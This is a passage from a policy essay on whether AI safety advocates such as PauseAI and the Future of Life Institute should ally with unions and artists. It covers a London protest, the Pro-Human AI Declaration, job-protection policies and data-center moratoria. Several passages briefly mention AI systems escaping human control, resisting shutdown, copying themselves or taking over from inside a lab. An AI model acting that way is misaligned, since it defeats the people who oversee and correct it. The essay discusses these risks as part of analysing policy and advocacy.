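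This is the event's clearest case of extinction losing attention, though nobody objected to discussing it. Half of one table cared about extinction most, but it became one item among many because each concern got one line on the list. The attendee admitted that giving extinction as much weight as everything else combined would have represented the table fairly but felt rude. Safety advocates who want a joint meeting to record how strongly people feel would have to ask for a vote, or for each person's main concern, before anyone starts a list.

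### How the press described it

The attendee planned to feel better about having gone if journalists described the march as being about extinction, and worse if they described it as being about billionaires. The actual coverage fell between the two.

*MIT Technology Review*'s report, which appears in Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), covers worries ranging from online junk and abusive images to killer robots and extinction. The reporter found the atmosphere pleasant, with little sense that human survival was at stake, and suggested that the wide range of interests and demands might be the reason. This is the best support in the coverage for the fear of dilution. But all three organizers quoted by name belonged to PauseAI, and between them they explained why AI might escape human control, why it could be the last problem people ever face and how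 campaigners could slow the companies down. The article barely mentioned Pull the Plug, which may have brought most of the crowd. Having people ready to talk to the press seems to have done more for PauseAI's coverage than its share of the marchers did.

Nine months later, in a report on another protest, Anadolu Ajansı described the February march as hundreds of people calling on OpenAI, Google and Meta to stop their work on advanced AI. That is closer to PauseAI's message than to its partner's. Real Media, an activist outlet, described a joint call for regulation by PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new movement.

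Extinction Rebellion's volunteer, who came as a mother and a creative worker, wrote, "We were asking for a pause." PauseAI's word had reached someone from another movement, but she may have meant something different by it. She described the feeling of the march as "a collective intake of breath", which sounds more like a wish to slow down and think than a demand for an audited halt to frontier training. Fournes had encouraged that reading when he told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". An ordinary word like "pause" can hold a conflationary alliance together even when one partner has defined it carefully.

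The complaints came from both sides. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono objected to too much "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" and to speakers who praised AI as a transformative technology. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) This marcher thought warnings about powerful AI were free advertising for the companies. The safety advocate on LessWrong heard the same speeches and thought they included too little about extinction. Their disagreement is some reason to doubt either one's account of how much attention extinction received.

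### What the groups did afterwards

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug then campaigned separately. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Miller said the message had suddenly clicked. At PauseAI's own London march that November, people carried placards calling AI the stupidest way to die, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Mills reported that they wanted a formal moratorium on advanced AI.

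Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to its December march with Extinction Rebellion. It listed complaints about copyright theft, data centers, misinformation and surveillance, and let trade unionists sign up to march in their own bloc. It again left out extinction and a pause. In its *About Us*, the group describes itself as against neither technology nor AI, but it still wants binding citizens' assemblies. Neither group had taken over the other's agenda.

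This is some evidence that separate organizations can cooperate for a day and then return to their own messages. It is also disappointing for anyone who hoped the march would start a mass movement. The largest growth in PauseAI's support came from alarming news and a researcher's public warning, and PauseAI didn't need a partner to benefit from either. The march didn't test whether an alliance would leave PauseAI free to bargain, because nobody in government offered it anything that its partners would have wanted it to refuse.

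A similar march in 2023 would have been riskier, because separate branding works when both partners are large enough to be noticed. The *MIT Technology Review* reporter saw two or three hecklers outside a talk by Sam Altman in London that May, and Miller remembers only two people at PauseAI UK's first protest. If a group that small had marched with a striking union, it could have kept its own web page and its own demand, but hardly anyone would have noticed them. It could not have supplied half of the placards or most of the people for reporters to quote.

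### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Four days after the London march, the Future of Life Institute published a list of principles with much more powerful supporters. It had gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026, to agree on the text. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics, organizers who had pressed Bernie Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump commentators. Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had sent out invitations and held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan beforehand.

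The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies end up dominating such meetings because of their size and money. The institute was therefore guarding against capture by the industry rather than by unions. It had less to fear from the unions because it hosted the meeting, chose the guests and would publish the result under its own name.

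Safety advocates were also well represented. The Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting lists the head of PauseAI US and two Center for AI Safety staff members as participants, along with people from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation. MIRI, whose 2024 strategy left coalition-building to others, sent its chief executive.

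According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the text came out of several workshops and the guests ratified it in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped with the drafting. Even the least popular item was approved by 94 percent of those present, so only about five people opposed it. Javorsky kept hearing guests say that they would never get to argue about their other differences if they got AI wrong. This is impressive agreement for such a group, but the institute had picked people likely to agree, and some of them were safety advocates approving their own demands. It is also easy to approve an item when you don't have to give up another to get it.

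More than 40 organizations backed the declaration when it appeared, according to NBC News in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. It now has the backing of 313 organizations and 908 individuals. The organizations include the teachers' federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that went on strike in 2023. The individuals include Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The AFL-CIO isn't on the list. The Verge first reported that it was, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but later corrected the supporter's name to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The federation represents millions of workers and has far more political weight than its technology institute.

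### Where the safety demands ended up

The official text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five themes. (AFP counted 34, perhaps because one version of the text lists a principle about honest claims for AI systems twice.) The prohibition on superintelligence is the third of seven principles under the first theme, "Keeping Humans in Charge". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that companies could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

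The same theme includes other catastrophic-risk demands. Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and developers could not build AI that copies itself, improves itself autonomously, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction. Independent overseers would review highly autonomous systems before development and could forbid them. This last principle is stronger than the licensing plan of October 2023, which required proof of safety only before deployment. With unions, churches and conservatives involved, the safety advocates' demands were at least as strong as those they made in 2023 in partnership with a youth movement.

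The word "safety" did change its meaning further down the list. The principle called "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing" would require companies to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts and worsened mental illness. In 2023, safety advocates had mostly wanted compulsory tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control. A legislator could do the minimum to honor the declaration by passing a law on chatbots and teenagers, and could truthfully call it pre-deployment safety testing. The earlier demand hasn't disappeared, because the principle on oversight covers more dangerous systems, but the name "safety testing" now refers to the chatbot tests.

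If the alliance diluted anyone's demands in the text, it was mostly those of the unions and artists. None of the 33 principles protects a particular job or mentions copyright. The closest ones on work call for sharing AI's benefits broadly and for democratic support before AI transforms work. People would also gain the right to delete their personal data from training sets, but this would help an illustrator only if her published pictures counted as personal data. The Future of Life Institute complains in the preamble that companies want to replace people as creators and then in most jobs, but it wrote the preamble in its own name.

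The AFL-CIO Tech Institute dealt with this by writing its own statement, which appears below the principles on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The institute called for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a voice for workers in AI research. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stressed the technology's limitations. A separate statement is useful in a limited alliance because an ally can record what the joint text leaves out without delaying that text or forcing everyone else to adopt its demands. Safety advocates could do the same if a union wrote the next declaration.

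But the supplement also suggests how little the Tech Institute promised. The institute supported "the spirit of the Principles" and affirmed the five themes by their titles, without mentioning superintelligence. The other signers are equally free, because the official text commits them only to the spirit of the principles. A union could sign and then decline to lobby for a prohibition on superintelligence without breaking a promise. The safety advocates kept their demand in the text, but such a loose commitment left them not knowing how many of their allies would work for it.

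### Attention in the announcement

Hardin's press release gives three examples of the principles: no legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The prohibition on superintelligence isn't among them. In the same release, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, talked about harm to children, lost jobs and the concentration of power. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn, lists much the same three measures. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who now works at Humans First, told Nguyen that the guests had quickly agreed on issues such as autonomous weapons, children's emotional attachment to AI and legal personhood.

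So the declaration shows some loss of attention, and the safety advocates caused it themselves. The word "extinction" does not appear in the preamble or the principles. The Future of Life Institute also left superintelligence out of its own press release, which no union could have forced it to do. The institute was starting an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, and it presumably chose the examples that would appeal to the most people. Its polling gave it some reason for that choice, since human control and the protection of children did better than a ban on superintelligence.

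Tegmark did bring up superintelligence with AFP, but he described it as something that "can replace every human job". A worker who fears for her job and a safety researcher who fears extinction can both support a ban on such a system. Their interests would diverge if a company promised to keep everyone employed while it went on developing superintelligence, because that would satisfy the worker but not the researcher.

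### A single demand

The Future of Life Institute had already tried a narrower alliance. Its superintelligence statement of October 2025 contained one demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the same two conditions for lifting it that later appeared in the declaration. A short introduction listed reasons ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, and signers could choose among them.

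The statement's brevity hardly reduced the diversity of its signers. A summary accompanying Hardin's release lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the first signers, along with Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and the businessman Richard Branson. All four also supported the declaration in 2026, so the institute hadn't needed 33 principles to attract them. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed as well, and the institute presented artists as one of the groups behind the ban, although their alliance with safety advocates gave them nothing on copyright.

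A one-sentence demand is harder to dilute than a long list. If the sentence contains only a prohibition, signers can't support its spirit while ignoring the prohibition, and press officers can't pick out more appealing examples to promote. Reporters may still write about the celebrities, but they have to say what the celebrities signed. If a signer later accepts a weak labelling law as a substitute, everyone can see that the law is not what the sentence demanded.

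The declaration's advantage was that it brought in organizations. Besides lending its name to a cause, as a prominent individual can, a teachers' union can send members to a legislator's office. Weingarten told Nguyen that her federation could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself, but that lawmakers would be nervous if it acted with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives. Such organizations usually need a joint text to include something for their own members. The protections for children were close to what her federation already wanted for schools, and she found that the two organizations had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it.

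Her plan also affects members' freedom to bargain, because a coalition that wants to frighten lawmakers has to discourage separate deals. Lawmakers have reason to be nervous about a coalition only if they can't satisfy its members separately. Neither the declaration nor the October statement forbids such deals. The Future of Life Institute could still accept compulsory testing in exchange for preemption, but the teachers and actors might not sign its next declaration. There is no public record of such an offer, so nobody has yet had to use the freedom that the limits on these alliances protect.

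Both methods would have been harder to use with labor in 2023. The AFL-CIO was objecting to the emphasis on existential risk that October, and its technology institute was still putting present harms first the following March. Two years later, the institute could accept a text containing a ban on superintelligence, provided that it endorsed only the spirit of the text and added its own demands underneath. Safety advocates might have got the same qualified support in 2023 if they had offered the same terms. Individual writers and actors would have been more likely to sign a one-sentence call for a pause without qualification, because they didn't need a union's permission.

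## Whether job protection conflicts with safety

A guild that signed a call for a pause would still want protection for its members, and would probably expect safety advocates to help it get some. Helping would harm the advocates' own cause if the protection made catastrophe more likely or a pause harder to win. Unions, safety advocates and politicians have proposed seven main kinds of policy, with these likely effects.

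| Policy | Jobs | Catastrophic risk | AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on replacing workers | Protect the jobs they cover | Little effect, except through labs' revenue | Some services stay more expensive |
| Bargaining over AI at work | Protects union members on terms they accept | Little effect outside AI companies | Workers keep the tools they like |
| Automation taxes | Make people cheaper relative to AI | Little effect if the tax falls on use, more if it falls on training | Prices rise |
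| Retraining and income support | Help people who have lost jobs | No direct effect | No loss |
| Pre-release testing | Little effect | Catches some dangerous models, but not those a company keeps to itself | Some products arrive later |
| Pause on frontier training | Protects jobs that current models can't do | Reduces the risk directly, if labs comply | Current tools remain, future ones arrive later |
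| Halt to data-center building | Costs construction jobs, may save others | Slows the growth of computing power, but labs keep their existing chips | All AI becomes scarcer, including harmless tools |

### Limits on use and limits on development

Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Such a rule would protect drivers' jobs well, because a company that still has to pay a driver saves little by automating the car. Passengers would miss out on cheaper rides. The risk of catastrophe would hardly change, since a lab can train a dangerous model without selling anything to a taxi company.

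Most job protection limits how AI is used, but catastrophe may come from training a system or from a model that a company keeps for its own use. A model could escape from a lab, or help its developers build a more dangerous successor, before it had any customers. Common Dreams describes Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which acknowledged that their programs had escaped human control. A limit on AI screenwriting or driverless cars would probably not have prevented those lapses.

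Deployment limits could even work against safety by pushing labs to use their models for internal research, which outsiders see least. A lab barred from selling its model as a replacement for accountants would still have the model and the chips, and its own research might be the most valuable use left for them. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a lab that expects to earn less may also build less.

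Testing before release has a similar gap, because a lab doesn't have to submit a model it never releases. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to close this gap with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled in September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems and to pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could in some cases go to prison for up to 20 years. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that Sanders plans to reintroduce the pause and the ban in 2027.

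Unions also want companies to test AI. The AFL-CIO promised to stop billionaires from "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies" in *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution from its June convention. Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, complained that hospital executives were using untested AI to push unsafe staffing levels and replace nurses' judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Nurses want to know how a tool affects patients on a ward, which requires a different test from checking whether it can help someone design a virus. But a regulator can require both tests, so they compete at most for staff and money. Neither test protects jobs, since a model could pass both and still replace nurses.

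The AFL-CIO also wants employers to bargain over the "development and deployment" of AI in the workplace. This would give a hospital's nurses a say in what the hospital builds or buys, but not in what Google trains. At an AI company, the same right could apply to frontier training, though few of those workers have a union. For people who value AI's benefits, bargaining has an advantage over a ban, because union members can accept a tool that makes their work easier, refuse one that only replaces them, or ask for more free time in return. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has been pressing for a 32-hour week, an idea that some AI advocates also like and that would not limit how much AI a car plant could use.

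### Tools that replace artists

The sharpest conflict with artists is over narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or drawing pictures. Many safety advocates want narrow AI to flourish. Some would like investors to move their money into it from general-purpose AI, and don't object to machines that put artists out of work. An illustrator is likely to have the opposite priorities, because she may already have lost commissions to image generators, while superintelligence does not exist yet. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research showing that, in online job markets, posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared, and posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT's release.

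A coalition that asked for a pause on frontier training and more money for narrow tools would therefore offer the illustrator nothing, and might make her situation worse. If it asked for strict limits on image generators instead, safety advocates would have to campaign against a technology that many of them like and few fear. They would also find it harder to reassure technology enthusiasts that a pause would leave most technology unaffected. The coalition could avoid this conflict by leaving narrow AI out of its demands, much as the Pro-Human AI Declaration left out particular jobs, but it would then do nothing to protect her work.

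Programmers, translators and paralegals have more reason to agree with safety advocates. The models that threaten their work are the general-purpose ones that labs are racing to improve, so a pause would protect the parts of their jobs that those models can't yet do. It would not bring back work that employers have already automated, and employers could keep finding new uses for existing models.

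Some unions have tried to distinguish between good and bad uses of AI instead of good and bad systems. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026) favors AI that supplements workers over AI that replaces them. Safety advocates could easily agree with that aim, but it would be difficult to enforce as a rule, because one lawyer may use a chatbot to help an assistant while another uses the same chatbot to do without one.

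### Taxing AI and supporting workers

An automation tax makes replacing people more expensive but doesn't forbid it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax on what providers charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The companies that supply the computing power would check the token count, since a model's developer has a reason to underreport it.

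Irwin and colleagues designed the token tax to avoid hindering AI development. It would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. That weakens it as job protection, because an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would presumably pay nothing as a business customer. They compare it with a tax on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform, and rate the FLOP tax as a high risk to innovation and the token tax as a low one. Safety advocates might prefer the FLOP tax because it could slow innovation. If it covered training, it would raise the cost of the largest training runs in particular. Unions and safety advocates could therefore agree that AI should be taxed but disagree about which tax to adopt.

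Retraining and income support are easier to agree on because they restrict nobody. Hazra and colleagues recommend both, along with better unemployment insurance. The AFL-CIO wants Congress to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose their jobs to trade. It also wants government, employers and technology companies to share the cost of a stronger safety net during the transition to AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, distinguishes compensation, which absorbs losses, from training, which helps workers and organizations adapt. Both responses take the technology largely as given. Neither directly addresses catastrophe, but they might make a pause harder to win, because people with a secure income have less reason to demand one.

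A public stake in AI companies could have a stronger effect of this kind. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held that stock and paid for people's benefits, voters would lose money whenever Congress slowed the companies down. Sanders supports both the fund and a pause without contradiction, but the fund could lead some of the people it was meant to help to oppose the pause.

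### How much a loss of revenue would delay a lab

Rules on AI use could slow frontier development indirectly by reducing what labs earn. In 2022, Casper used this argument to support copyright restrictions, and it applies equally to job protection. The size of the effect depends on how fast labs are growing.

Suppose that a rule removes 20 percent of a lab's revenue. Suppose also that the lab's spending on development follows its revenue and triples every year, with or without the rule. When the rule takes effect, the lab can spend only 0.8 times as much as it would have spent. It returns to its original level of spending after *t* years, where

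0.8 × 3^t = 1

t = ln(1.25) / ln(3) ≈ 0.2 years.

That is about 2.4 months, and the lab stays that far behind its old schedule however large it gets. Under the same assumptions, a rule that removed half of the revenue would cause a delay of 7.6 months. A rule would have to remove about 42 percent to cause a six-month delay, the length of the pause proposed in the 2023 pause letter. A 10 percent tax on the lab's sales would delay the lab by five weeks if it bore the whole cost, and by less if customers paid part of it.

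These are large losses for short delays. Few job protections would cost a lab close to 20 percent of its revenue. The Hollywood writers' contract, for example, would cost a lab far less, because film studios are a small part of the market for AI.

The assumption that spending follows revenue could overstate or understate the delay. Investors who expect a lab to earn a fortune later could cover the shortfall, in which case there would be no delay. But investors might instead see the rule as a sign that governments will never let AI replace most workers. If the lab's value depends on replacing those workers, investors could withdraw far more than the lost 20 percent.

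If the lab pays for its growth out of revenue, a permanent loss of 20 percent could also slow that growth from 3 times a year to 2.4 times. The loss would compound, and the lab would need almost 3.8 years to reach the spending it would otherwise have reached in three, a delay of about nine months.

Progress also depends on more than spending. Better algorithms can make up for a smaller budget, especially once AI does much of the research. A rule against replacing workers might even speed up a lab's research for a while, because having fewer customers could free up chips for training. And if the rule applies to only one lab or country, customers may switch to competitors elsewhere and fund their training runs instead.

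In 2023, labs depended more on investors and less on customers, so a rule that cut their revenue would probably have delayed them by less than 2.4 months unless it frightened investors. Job protection therefore looks like a weak way to slow frontier AI.

### Data centers and the building trades

Building fewer data centers would slow AI development more directly, but it would also put safety advocates in conflict with some of the unions they might want as allies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would halt the building of AI data centers nationwide until there were strong safeguards to ensure that AI was safe, that workers shared in its economic gains and that data centers didn't raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment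 to countries without comparable safeguards. It would cover new data centers and upgrades that need 20 megawatts of power or more, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The moratorium is a blunt safety measure. Labs could keep training on the chips they already had, and they might divert computing power from customers to do it. But they could not expand at their present pace in the United States, and the export ban would make it harder to expand abroad. The halt would also hold back useful tools, because a hospital's diagnostic software may run in the same kind of data center as frontier training. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle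 over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that hospitals and universities would need the data centers.

The building trades have a more immediate reason to object. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) quotes an official's estimate that data centers provide at least 40 percent of the hours worked by members of central Ohio's building trades council. For an electricians' local in the Washington area, the figure was at least half. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years but was now assembling a class of more than 200. The IBEW, the main electricians' union, says in *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) that 45 to 70 percent of a typical data center's construction costs go to electrical subcontractors.

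In May 2026, the IBEW urged all of its about 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data-center construction. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the UA, took the same side in July after Representative Frank Pallone endorsed a national moratorium. The union promised in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) that its president, Mark McManus, would keep fighting to protect the work. Union opposition also helped defeat state bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

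By September some of these unions were campaigning alongside AI companies. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank had formed an alliance with the electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators. The alliance planned to start in seven states, where it would work with officials on data center standards and try to prevent moratoriums.

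These unions accept regulation that does not stop construction. NABTU (2026), the umbrella organization of the building trades, praised a Senate bill that set labor standards for data-center projects. The AFL-CIO's convention asked for union labor on the projects and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to compromise with the unions, since their bill also aims to ensure union labor and prevailing wages. But guaranteeing good wages after the moratorium does little to help electricians while it lasts. Todd Vachon, who studies labor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers with nothing to build are "basically on unemployment until their unemployment runs out."

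McManus defends his union's position partly by arguing that refusing to build would achieve nothing, because "the data centers would still be getting built." He is probably right about a boycott, since only about a third of the workers on data-center projects are likely to be union members and contractors could hire others. The labs give a similar reason for not pausing alone, but neither argument applies to a law that would bind everyone. McManus also opposes such a law, so his real objection is the loss of work.

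Stephen Lerner, a veteran union organizer, thinks the building trades are mistaken about their own interests. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he notes that the unionized share of American construction workers has fallen from 80 percent at the end of the Second World War to 11 percent. He argues that when a huge project pays well, union members leave ordinary jobs for it and nonunion contractors take over those jobs. He says this happened in Washington when its subway was built in the 1970s and 1980s, and he expects the data-center boom to end the same way. NABTU's record membership in 2025 explains why union leaders aren't persuaded, but it doesn't refute Lerner, because he is predicting what will follow the boom.

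Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could ask AI companies for commitments on safety and job protection, because the companies need the unions' support as public opposition to data centers grows. For example, a union could refuse to speak in favor of a data center at a council meeting unless the lab that would use it accepted outside testing. This would serve the building trades' interests better than a moratorium, but they would risk some goodwill with the companies for a demand that few of their members had made.

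The conflict affects other unions too. About half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders in April when he called for the moratorium, but only those from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown. Of those two unions, only the nurses' had formally endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten, who also stood with him, said that the teachers' federation was asking for safeguards instead and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family." An ally's loyalty to other unions can thus limit what it will support, even when its own members, like the teachers, have no data center jobs to lose.

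Safety advocates could reduce the conflict by asking for limits on training instead of construction. An electrician gets the same pay for wiring a building whatever the owner runs in it. Sanders and Casar's September bill takes this approach, restricting AI development rather than data centers. The building trades might still object, since companies are building data centers partly because they expect to train larger models. But an indirect effect on demand is a harder case to make to legislators than the loss of a project in their district. A halt to construction does have the advantage of being popular. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in November 2026.

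### Lost jobs and lost control

Workers and safety advocates both have reason to worry about what the labs are trying to build. Hazra and colleagues point out that OpenAI wants to automate most of the software industry, and that much of the appeal of artificial general intelligence is that it would automate work. An AI that could do nearly every job would need the broad abilities that make safety advocates worry about losing control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. A system that could replace most office workers would probably qualify, so the ban would be a strong form of job protection even though it has no rules about firing workers.

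The AI systems that threaten jobs only partly overlap with those that threaten safety. A model that was good only at designing viruses could cause a catastrophe without replacing many workers. Many jobs could also be lost to a collection of narrow tools that stay under human control.

Some researchers also argue that losing jobs could itself cause people to lose control. Hazra and colleagues want AI safety researchers to treat work as part of their subject, because people influence society through their labor as well as through their votes and purchases. Irwin and colleagues explain how this influence might disappear, in a process known as gradual disempowerment. Governments need workers to produce things and pay taxes, so they have to give some weight to what workers want. If AI takes over production, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and people lose the power that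 came from being needed and would find it harder to demand anything, including limits on AI.

Irwin and colleagues compare it with states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue. They count Saudi Arabia and Oman among these states, and they exaggerate when they write that most people in them live in abject poverty. Such neglect is not inevitable, since Norway has plenty of oil and a government that answers to its voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which supports their view that countries should act before the money arrives.

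Someone who accepts this argument would also have to judge job policies differently. Income support would keep people alive and comfortable but leave them dependent on whoever paid for it. A token tax would replace lost revenue but would not make governments depend on their citizens again. Collective bargaining and limits on replacing workers would do more, because they keep people in positions where a strike or a refusal matters. These measures would have to cover much of the economy for many years, and countries that adopted them would have to compete with those that had not.

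Hazra and colleagues cite a distinction between two kinds of existential risk to answer the objection that AI safety should deal only with catastrophe. A decisive risk is a single event, such as a takeover by rogue AI, while an accumulative risk builds up as institutions weaken. They place their own concerns in the second category. This is a reasonable way to bring jobs into AI safety, but the two kinds of risk still need different remedies. Stronger unions elsewhere would do little to stop a sudden takeover by a model inside a lab.

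Hazra and colleagues' own recommendations show how protecting jobs can conflict with safety. They see some logic in slowing AI down but doubt that a slowdown would last, because development would move to other countries or companies. They also want researchers to work on open AI, with data and weights available to everyone, so that a few large companies can't control the technology. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Open weights might well help workers by encouraging competition. But if a released model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall every copy, and people could retrain it to remove its safeguards. The researchers complain that companies rush out models and seldom withdraw them, and they observe that cheap fine-tuning helps people evade tools for detecting AI text. A safety advocate could cite both points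 against open weights for the most capable models.

Union leaders in 2026 sometimes used language close to that of safety advocates. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous." In its June resolution, the federation demanded a say in "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI, which in principle includes not developing it. The resolution's section on AI mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, and its eight principles deal mainly with rights at work, copyright, training and transparency. A safety advocate could cite the word "whether" to argue for a pause, but the AFL-CIO has not made that argument itself.

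### Which job aims safety advocates could support

Job-protection goals help safety most when they give workers influence over AI development. The AFL-CIO's call for a workers' voice in AI research could make labs safer if it covered frontier labs and let staff object to dangerous projects. The broader goal of keeping AI from doing nearly all work also helps, because the most direct way to achieve it is a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Taxes are similarly helpful only if they make frontier training more expensive.

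Most union demands, such as safety drivers, shorter working weeks, retraining and the writers' rules on credit, would neither prevent a catastrophe nor make one much more likely. Safety advocates could have supported the writers' and actors' AI demands in 2023 without setting back their own goal much, apart from the time it took. They could have expected goodwill and perhaps some signatures in return, but not much delay in AI development.

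Three aims conflict with demands to reduce catastrophic risk or with what safety advocates want from AI. Open weights for frontier models would make a pause harder to enforce. Broad limits on narrow AI would block useful tools and add little safety. Data center construction jobs depend on the expansion that a pause is meant to slow. Those jobs were a smaller obstacle in 2023, but a coalition formed then that included the AFL-CIO would have had to stay together when the building trades later signed agreements with OpenAI.

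## Whether an alliance would have looked partisan or anti-technology

A coalition that included the AFL-CIO would also have looked Democratic. The federation endorsed President Biden for re-election in June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, and Hollywood was widely known to favor Democrats. Safety advocates had reason to fear that Republicans would turn against a testing law if such groups asked for it. Even if no Republicans had been put off, engineers and donors who like technology might have mistaken safety advocates for opponents of it.

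### How an issue comes to belong to a party

Few voters have a settled opinion about how to test a frontier model, so most would follow politicians and organizations they already trust. When one party's leaders adopt a cause, the other party's leaders can gain by attacking it. Donors and activists then sort themselves between the two sides, and a politician who disagrees with their own party risks losing a primary. The public can split along party lines in this way without any new facts about the issue. In 2008 John McCain and Barack Obama both promised to cap American carbon emissions, but a few years later that promise would have badly hurt a Republican running for president.

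Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, compares AI safety to climate change. He told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that safety advocates had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs." He recommends bipartisan messaging, because causes run into divisive topics as they grow. An alliance with unions would have brought in some of those topics immediately. A Republican senator might gladly require tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons but refuse to back a coalition that also wants stronger bargaining rights.

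Another lesson De Simone takes from climate change is that safety advocates shouldn't let industry set the narrative, because oil companies such as Exxon knowingly lied about fossil fuels. This makes an alliance look less risky. If companies with money at stake helped polarize climate policy, AI companies could do the same to AI policy with or without an alliance.

Safety advocates needed Republican support in 2023. Republicans controlled the House, and the Democrats and their allies held 51 Senate seats, nine short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Hawley's work with Blumenthal on licensing was valuable for that reason. Advocates depended on Republicans much less after the November 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats with 56 seats would need only four Republicans. Losing Republican goodwill would therefore have done more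 damage in 2023 than it would now.

### The view that opposition belonged on the left

One writer on an effective altruism forum argued in early 2025 that safety advocates had little say in whether opposition to AI became partisan. The people promoting AI had chosen the political right, the writer said, so opposition would end up on the left, which already distrusted big business and favored regulation. If safety advocates didn't accept this, some other left-wing movement would leave them behind.

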